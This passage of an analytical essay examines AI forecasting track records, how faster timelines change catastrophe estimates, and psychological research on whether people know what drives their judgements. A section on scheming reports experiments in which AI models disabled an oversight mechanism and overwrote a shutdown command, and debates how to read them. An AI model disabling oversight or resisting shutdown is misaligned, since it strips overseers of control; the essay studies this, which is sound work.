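Experts did worse than superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both green technology and AI. This general belief that the world changes slowly made them less wrong about hydrogen but more wrong about AI.

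*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public but did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

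### Why accuracy did not settle the argument about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had shared a view of existential risk, everyone else would have had some reason to move toward it.

This result supports neither side, but it is a weak test. The accuracy score combined AI questions with questions about hydrogen and bioweapons, so a participant who foresaw the progress in language models but expected cheap hydrogen could have finished with an ordinary score. Even perfect forecasts of AI benchmarks would show only that someone understood how fast AI was improving. The concerned and skeptical groups in the institute's later debate mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming this century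 but disagreed about what it would do.

A larger set of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favor the experts' view of progress by nine to one.

### Whether forecasters kept making the same mistake

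Repeated surprises in the same direction suggest that forecasters reasoned badly, because someone who learned from earlier surprises should no longer err in a predictable direction. A single surprise doesn't show this, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

Forecasts also fell short outside the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks including MATH, and the actual results fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

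AI progress also outran some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026), who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, compares some of its forecasts with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He expected faster progress than most members, but predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

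The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Some cautious forecasts were right. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, while leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Progress also sometimes fell short of high expectations. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had taken seriously the possibility that by August 2025 AI would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person eight hours. That didn't happen, which counted against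 the fastest scenario he had considered, even though the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. The same benchmark result can therefore be a reason for one person to expect AI sooner and for another to expect it later, depending on what each had expected beforehand.

Todd traces his errors to two assumptions. When progress sped up in 2024, he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On the curve they tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterward. This is his own account, but the assumptions are specific enough for others to check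 against his forecasts.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, also reversed a view for a specific reason. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and suspected they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he writes that this is "clearly no longer the case" now that they solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him an interest in the new view, but he had stated an assumption that events could refute and acknowledged it when they did.

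### How the expert panel's forecasts changed

The panel can show revision more directly because its members answer some questions more than once. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average answers of those who responded both times.

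| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their views about twice as much as experts did, and the gap between the two groups roughly halved. We would expect this if both groups were learning from the same events, because superforecasters had considered those events less likely and so had more reason to change their views. The public's views hardly changed, perhaps because few people follow AI benchmarks closely.

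The averages don't show how inconsistent individual answers were. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. It is hard to see why 11% would conclude from those nine months that AI will matter much less. Some may have had a reason, but others probably just answered a vague question differently the second time.

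Superforecasters' dates have also caught up with experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier survey wave, the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

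In February 2026, the institute had already called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on one question. They expected AI to beat top human forecasters on a benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), arguing that the full report differs greatly from the institute's summary. By July, AI agents had matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark.

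Even the revised forecasts were soon out of date. When the spring survey opened on April 20, the best AI model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

### Expecting AI sooner and expecting it to be dangerous

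A person's estimate of AI risk depends on how likely powerful AI is to arrive by a given date, and on how likely a catastrophe is if it does. Benchmarks and revenue are mainly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can move their expected date by decades without changing how likely they think a catastrophe would be once it arrives.

The panel's answers suggest that many people judge the size of AI's impact separately from whether it will be good. Superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact more than experts did, but were also more likely to expect it to be good. About 70% of them thought AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

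In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely a catastrophe was under different assumptions about AI progress, defining a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates with no scenario specified.

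| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

(All figures are expert medians.)

Suppose that a forecaster accepts the medians for 2100, considers only the slow and rapid scenarios, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Her overall estimate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

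After a year of surprising results, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

Her estimate has nearly doubled, though she still thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before. If she changed only how likely she thinks rapid progress is, her estimate could not exceed 10%, even if she became certain of it. She would have to raise the risk in the rapid scenario to about 40% to reach an overall estimate of 25% while giving rapid progress a 60% chance, and faster benchmark progress alone gives her little reason to do that.

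For many skeptics the ceiling is much lower. The median skeptic in the 2023 debate gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and ended with a 0.12% estimate of existential catastrophe. If all of that risk comes from futures with powerful AI, certainty about its arrival would raise the estimate to only about 0.13%. This may help explain how someone could be badly wrong about the speed of progress and see little reason to change their p(doom). The estimate should rise more for someone who had expected the danger after 2100 and now expects it decades earlier. That might be true of the debate's skeptics, who placed most of the danger in later centuries.

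Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That expectation could explain why a forecaster might predict serious accidents but not a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

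AI models' forecasts also link capability to risk. In September 2026, the institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Their median estimate was 12.3%, more than twice the experts' figure. The estimate for 2030 rose modestly, by a factor of 1.42, when the forecasts assumed a fairly large surprise, with AI capabilities six months later at the 75th percentile of what each model had forecast.

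Survey designers can ask separately about the arrival of AI advances and their consequences. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did so in a pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Participants imagined particular results on tests of AI's ability to do AI research, then estimated how likely AI progress was to accelerate and how that would affect society. If participants later revise their answers, researchers can see which of the two beliefs changed.

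### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts in public every few months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In spring they moved toward earlier dates, and Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed.

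The next revision, in November, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. In November, the forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

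Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then applied Bayes' rule by using their model to simulate many possible paths for AI progress and keeping only those that matched METR's estimate. Across these paths, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the paths to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May. Simple extrapolations from recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

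The elimination step works well if the model is sound and only some of its inputs were wrong. But when a model gives what happened a probability of less than 4%, the model itself may be wrong, and then the few remaining paths are not a reliable guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had failed and reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate was also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several simpler methods agree with the new forecast, which makes it less dependent on the model, although most of them extend the same recent acceleration.

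Later that month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop.

In its post, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for such an AI much earlier, but repeated the familiar judgment that companies are not on track to align it. Lifland and colleagues consider a pause more urgent now because the new dates leave less time to solve alignment. It was also easier for them to revise toward a scenario they had already published than away from it, though in February they had reported that events were moving more slowly than the scenario predicted.

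People can raise their estimate of near-term risk because they expect powerful AI sooner, because they think it would be more dangerous, or both. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Expecting powerful AI sooner could be enough to produce such a change. Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If they raise the chance of arrival by 2030 from 25% to 75%, their estimate of a catastrophe around then rises from 10% to 30%. If they always thought arrival by 2100 was 95% likely, their estimate for the century stays at 38%.

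### One set of experiments, two readings

Evidence about how AI systems behave bears more directly on the danger, but people disagree about what it means. One example is the argument over "scheming", where an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behavior, gave models a goal such as making public transport more efficient and told them that nothing else mattered. The models then came across information suggesting that their developers wanted something different, and some of them disabled an oversight mechanism when they had the opportunity.

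Apollo's researchers concluded that several leading models could scheme and did so readily. They wrote that the transcripts "make it very clear that models understand that they are scheming". That conclusion assumes the reasoning a model writes before acting is a fair record of why it acts. People who find the result alarming usually also assume instrumental convergence, so they see crude scheming in a test as an early form of what more capable systems will do well.

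*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, draws a different comparison. In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives in Africa. But he recorded every session, and after many hours of watching the videos he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace published the negative result, and funding for the field collapsed.

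Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They assume that a claim about an AI's intentions needs evidence that rules out more ordinary explanations. In Apollo's experiment, for example, the model was told that nothing else mattered, so it may have been following instructions. They do not dismiss the risk, and they give theoretical reasons to think scheming is possible. They disagree with the alarmed reading mostly about the likelihood ratio. Two hypothetical readers can illustrate this. Both start with a 20% probability that advanced AI systems will tend to develop hidden goals of their own.

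| | Alarmed reader | Skeptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the result if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the result if it is false | 30% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.06 |
| Posterior | 43% | 21% |

The readers differ only in how often they would expect a model without hidden goals to disable oversight after such an instruction. Researchers can test that by comparing results with and without the instruction. They can also test whether written reasoning is reliable. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. Some people took the omission as a sign of deception, but it could equally mean that the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. That would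 also weaken the case for believing an apparent confession of scheming.

Better controls would not remove the whole disagreement. In another experiment, models working through mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, even after researchers had explicitly told them not to. Obedience can't explain that, but a habit of finishing tasks learned in training might. A skeptic could find this explanation reassuring because it involves no plot against the developers. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence would find it worrying, because that theory predicts that a system will resist shutdown merely to finish its work. The two could agree about why the models did it and still disagree about whether the habit would survive in a much more capable system.

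## Whether people can see what drives their own judgements

People can usually say why they find an experiment on AI scheming alarming or inconclusive. Their reasons would be a good guide to their background assumptions if they knew what had led them to their judgment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people know what leads them to their judgments, mostly using choices far simpler than a judgment about AI, and they still disagree.

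### Misreported causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one study, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

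In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. This pair was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such cues, the word pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

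Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own judgments much as they would explain a stranger's, by looking for a plausible cause. They are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging, after which they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third said the hint had helped. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. All of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

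People can even get the direction of cause and effect wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating, although these hardly differed between the two interviews. Students who saw the cold version insisted their dislike of him had not affected those ratings. They thought his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

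In an experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson also describe, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen freely moved toward the position they had defended. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the old one. Students in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. People whose views on AI have changed might therefore sincerely misreport the priors they started with.

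Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people misreport causes in ordinary life. Their own predictions were also poor, since most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people.

### Defending answers they did not give

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues tested explanations more directly by asking people to explain choices they had not made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the experiment. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other photograph instead.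 Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment ended. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than a preference between two strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck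 there and exposed a new set of statements. Two of these reversed statements the participants had rated, with their original ratings still beside them.

The experimenters then had people read out three of their answers and explain them. Participants caught about 47% of the reversals, counting those they said only afterward had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the position they had just rejected. The undetected reversals moved answers an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Some of them reversed strong opinions, as people missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

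People had some reason to trust the form, since it had their own marks on it. Those who noticed a reversed answer usually assumed they had misread the question. Those who accepted one may have thought much the same, then tried to work out what they must have meant. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by setting no time limit and telling people that the researchers had no political agenda, but it is still hard to contradict an interviewer who says "so you do agree that". The experiment is better evidence about how people explain their opinions than about whether they have any. If someone can argue fluently for an answer they never gave, a fluent argument is weak evidence that the reasons in it led to the answer.

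Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals. Having a strong view on the particular statement helped, as did involvement in the subject. Among politically active people, those who discussed current controversies caught more reversals on the spot than those who discussed abstract principles.

### Seeing bias in other people

Someone who learns about these experiments might accept that most people misjudge what influences them and still make an exception for themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students to rate how much they and the average American showed eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might have thought, perhaps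 correctly, that they reasoned better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves an average of 5.05 and the average classmate 5.85, a smaller gap. A survey of 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport also found that people considered themselves less biased than those around them.

The students did, however, rate themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, though that difference could have been due to chance. People usually find out about these failings because they feel nervous or miss a deadline. Someone who reads a hostile article too critically gets no comparable signal, because unfair criticism feels much the same as fair criticism to the person making it.

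The blind spot is easy to reproduce but harder to interpret. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found it for all 18 biases examined in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the larger experiment, participants rated their own bias at 4.20 out of 7 and the average respondent's at 4.73. However, the wording of the questions may create part of this gap. A typical question begins with the statement that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people generally. Anyone who believes this should rate the average respondent as biased, and 74% of participants rated them above the middle of the scale. The statement is weaker evidence about any one person, and only about half of participants rated themselves above the middle. The gap also doesn't show whether people underestimate their own bias or overestimate everyone else's.

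More intelligent people don't seem to have smaller bias blind spots. In 2012 West, Meserve and Stanovich found larger blind spots among people who did better on measures of reasoning. The size of someone's blind spot was mostly unrelated to their performance on tests of the biases themselves, so people who thought they were less biased than others generally weren't. Mandel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between cognitive ability and the blind spot, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variation. An earlier study, which used people's recollections of their verbal test scores, had found no such relationship.

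Intelligence protects against some errors, but it may give little protection against favoring one's own side. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that West and her co-authors had written that smarter people are less prone to most biases, though a *New Yorker* article took their 2012 results to mean the opposite. In Mandel and colleagues' second experiment, people with higher ability were less influenced by an irrelevant number when making an estimate, and less likely to judge a decision by its outcome. But in a task described by Stanovich and colleagues (2013), people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability. So although the participants in the AI debate are mostly very good at reasoning, that is not much reassurance that they argue evenly.

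### Evidence that people do know their own reasons

In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) argue that psychologists have greatly exaggerated how unaware people are of what drives their decisions. They say a fair test of awareness should ask about information that people actually used, come as soon as possible after the decision, give people the same reminders they had when deciding, and not be open to distortion by things like a wish to look good.

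Newell and Shanks think the stocking study fails the test of relevance. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair if it seems at least as good as the one before. Since the pairs are identical, this rule leads to the last pair. The shopper compared quality throughout, so the shopper is right to report quality as the reason and to deny choosing by position. They compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

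Better questions can also reveal knowledge that poor ones miss. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers, the weight they said they gave to different pieces of information correlated only 0.34 with the weight inferred statistically from their decisions. But putting numbers on one's own habits is hard. In a later study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months afterward, they looked at 12 charts, each showing how much weight one doctor's decisions had given to factors such as age and cholesterol, and picked the three that seemed most like their own approach. About 48% included their own chart, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

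The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers used their choices to calculate how much weight they had given it. In two studies of homes, the average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. For choices between real movies, it was 0.57.

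About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also paid observers to work out the weights from each participant's choices. Participants did clearly better than these observers, so they were probably not just inferring their reasons from their choices, which is what Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests people do. When Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

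The conditions were favorable, because the researchers listed the features that might matter and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had weighed all of them or looked only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% got the method completely right, compared with about 17% by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from worse than chance to nearly perfect, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not noticeably more accurate.

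The optimistic and pessimistic results are partly about different questions. Newell and Shanks give the example of someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy. She got this belief from her mother but has forgotten that. She knows the immediate reason for her choice but not the more distant cause, and Newell and Shanks reasonably deny that this makes the choice unconscious. But someone trying to examine a prior may need to know the distant cause. Maya, the student whom a housing lottery placed among people worried about AI, might accurately report that an argument about self-improving systems strongly influences her, yet have no idea whether it would have convinced her if she had been around Leo's friends instead.

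### Motivated reasoning and ordinary priors

People may also fail to see an influence because they don't want to see it. *Self-Knowledge*, a review of this research, distinguishes this unwillingness from cases where people have no access to what is going on in their minds. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by what a person wants to be true or wants to avoid facing. It doesn't require conscious dishonesty, since someone might examine unwelcome evidence closely, accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny, and feel careful throughout.

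The best-known claim about motivated reasoning and ability comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. In an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017, about 1,100 Americans read a small table of results. Some saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, because 84% of non-users improved compared with 75% of users, even though more users improved in total. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime.

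People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table correctly more often than others. With the gun table, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The liberals and conservatives who were best able to do the calculation therefore disagreed with each other the most. Kahan attributes this to people using their abilities to defend beliefs that tie them to their group. In *Key Insight*, a post on his project's website, he treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the values people share with those close to them. He doesn't think many people define themselves by an ideology.

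The finding about numeracy has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who reasoned better held fewer misperceptions about the disease, across countries and parties. One round of American surveys showed some sign that they were also more polarized, but another did not.

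*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes a more basic problem with the experiments. Researchers often sort participants by party and treat any difference in how they respond to evidence as the effect of party loyalty. But members of different parties also have different beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs should affect how they judge new evidence. The notes to a podcast interview with Tappin, *How does your identity influence what you believe*, call this alternative explanation "plain old boring prior beliefs".

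A calculation shows how priors could produce the same pattern. Suppose two people read a new paper on whether current safety training will fail in much more capable AI systems. One starts out 80% sure that it will, and the other 20% sure. Both think the paper has a 50% chance of being sound, that a sound paper is right 90% of the time, and that an unsound one is right half the time.

| | Worried reader | Skeptical reader |
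|---|---|---|
| Prior that safety training will fail | 80% | 20% |
| Chance the paper is sound, before seeing its result | 50% | 50% |
| Chance it is sound if it finds that training will fail | 60% | 34% |
| Chance it is sound if it finds that training will work | 34% | 60% |

Each reader rates the paper more highly when it agrees with them. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and neither prefers a particular answer, though an onlooker would probably suspect bias. Their estimates also move in the same direction. If the paper finds that training will fail, the worried reader's probability of failure should rise from 80% to about 90%, and the skeptical reader's from 20% to about 37%. There would be more reason to suspect bias if the skeptic called the paper weak and stayed at 20%.

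Prior beliefs are a less obvious excuse for wrong answers in Kahan's experiment, because participants only had to say what the table showed. An opinion about gun control doesn't justify misreading a table, but it could justify checking a surprising answer, as an accountant might add up a column again when the total looks wrong. If numerate people recalculated only when their first impression surprised them, they would make more mistakes in favor of their own side than against it, even if they had no wish to protect it.

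In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020), the same three researchers tried to separate the two explanations by measuring people's prior beliefs about the facts and adjusting for them. Political identity still affected how people judged evidence, so prior beliefs did not explain everything. But they found no evidence that political identity had a stronger effect on better reasoners. Instead, better reasoning seemed to strengthen the effect of prior beliefs.

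Adjusting for people's priors can miss the influence of a motive that shaped those priors years before the experiment. Someone who has avoided every alarming book about AI might have a low estimate of the risk and still respond to new evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Researchers who measured that person's prior first would find nothing wrong.

### A motive that someone noticed

Timothy Gowers writes that he put off the subject of AI risk for fear of the duties it might bring. Someone had once told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and not become a vegetarian, so he never read it and went on eating meat, only slightly uncomfortably. He resisted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for what he calls "Peter-Singerish reasons". When he finally had a copy, he read it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

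A low prior doesn't explain this well. People who are confident that a book is wrong may not bother to read it, but they have little reason to fear it will persuade them. Gowers seems to have thought the book might persuade him. A standard Bayesian who expected to be persuaded would already have raised their estimate, and would gain nothing by not reading it.

He later cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he cared more about animal welfare. The arguments for it had presumably not improved, but accepting them would now mean giving up less. We would expect this if reluctance to give up meat had made him less receptive to the arguments, although eating less meat may simply have made him think about animals more often.

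Avoidance is probably one of the easier motives to notice, because an unread book is a visible sign of it. It is harder to notice a motive that affects one's judgement while reading. In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He says he offered little more than beginners' objections, and he could hardly tell by introspection whether his reluctance had made them seem stronger than they were. He started reading partly because of an invitation, not through introspection alone. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety, and he decided that if he accepted, he ought to think harder about the risk.

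Gowers's motive made him less inclined to worry about AI. People who have built a career on AI risk may have the opposite motive, and would find it just as uncomfortable to examine.

### How far the findings apply to AI risk

None of these experiments asked about AI risk. The results about small influences on unfamiliar judgments are the most likely to apply to it. For example, the answer buttons in the AI Impacts polls seem to have lowered people's estimates, and Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that few people would mention the buttons if asked how they arrived at their answer.

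Choice blindness probably applies more to the public than to specialists. A member of the public who had just rated extinction as unlikely might well defend the opposite answer if a trick form showed it as theirs, but a researcher who has been saying 10% for years would notice if the form showed 90%. Specialists might be less alert to a reversal in a supporting assumption that they may never have had to state, such as whether governments respond well to accidents. Researchers could test these predictions by using Hall and colleagues' clipboard method with statements about AI.

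The teacher experiment suggests that a person who distrusts the heads of AI companies may find their safety research unconvincing because of that distrust, yet believe the weak research caused it. This would be harder to test. The bias blind spot would make it easier to see in an opponent. Critics of Anthropic's warnings point to its plans to sell shares, and people who worry about AI can point to the money that skeptics would lose if development stopped. Either explanation might be correct, but people on each side will probably be more convinced by the explanation of their opponents' views than by the explanation of their own.

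Morris and colleagues' results are grounds for more optimism, but estimating AI risk differs from choosing between homes because nobody supplies a list of the features that matter, and most people make one estimate instead of a hundred choices. Researchers could make the tasks more alike by describing a hundred possible futures that differ in features such as the speed of AI progress, the number of competing companies and the strictness of regulation. Forecasters would estimate the risk in each and then report how much each feature had influenced them. If their reports were as accurate as those of the people choosing homes, they would deserve some trust, at least for the features on the list.

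Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate seemed poor at predicting what would change their minds, which is a reason not to expect too much of people's ability to see what drives their judgements. But predicting a change of mind may be harder than explaining a judgement already made.

Memory may be the greatest obstacle to finding an old prior. Like the students who wrote essays against their own opinions, people who have gradually come to fear AI may feel that they always did, and those who have stopped worrying may forget how worried they were. Todd could trace his forecasting errors to two assumptions because he had written his forecasts down.

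## Ways to make a prior explicit

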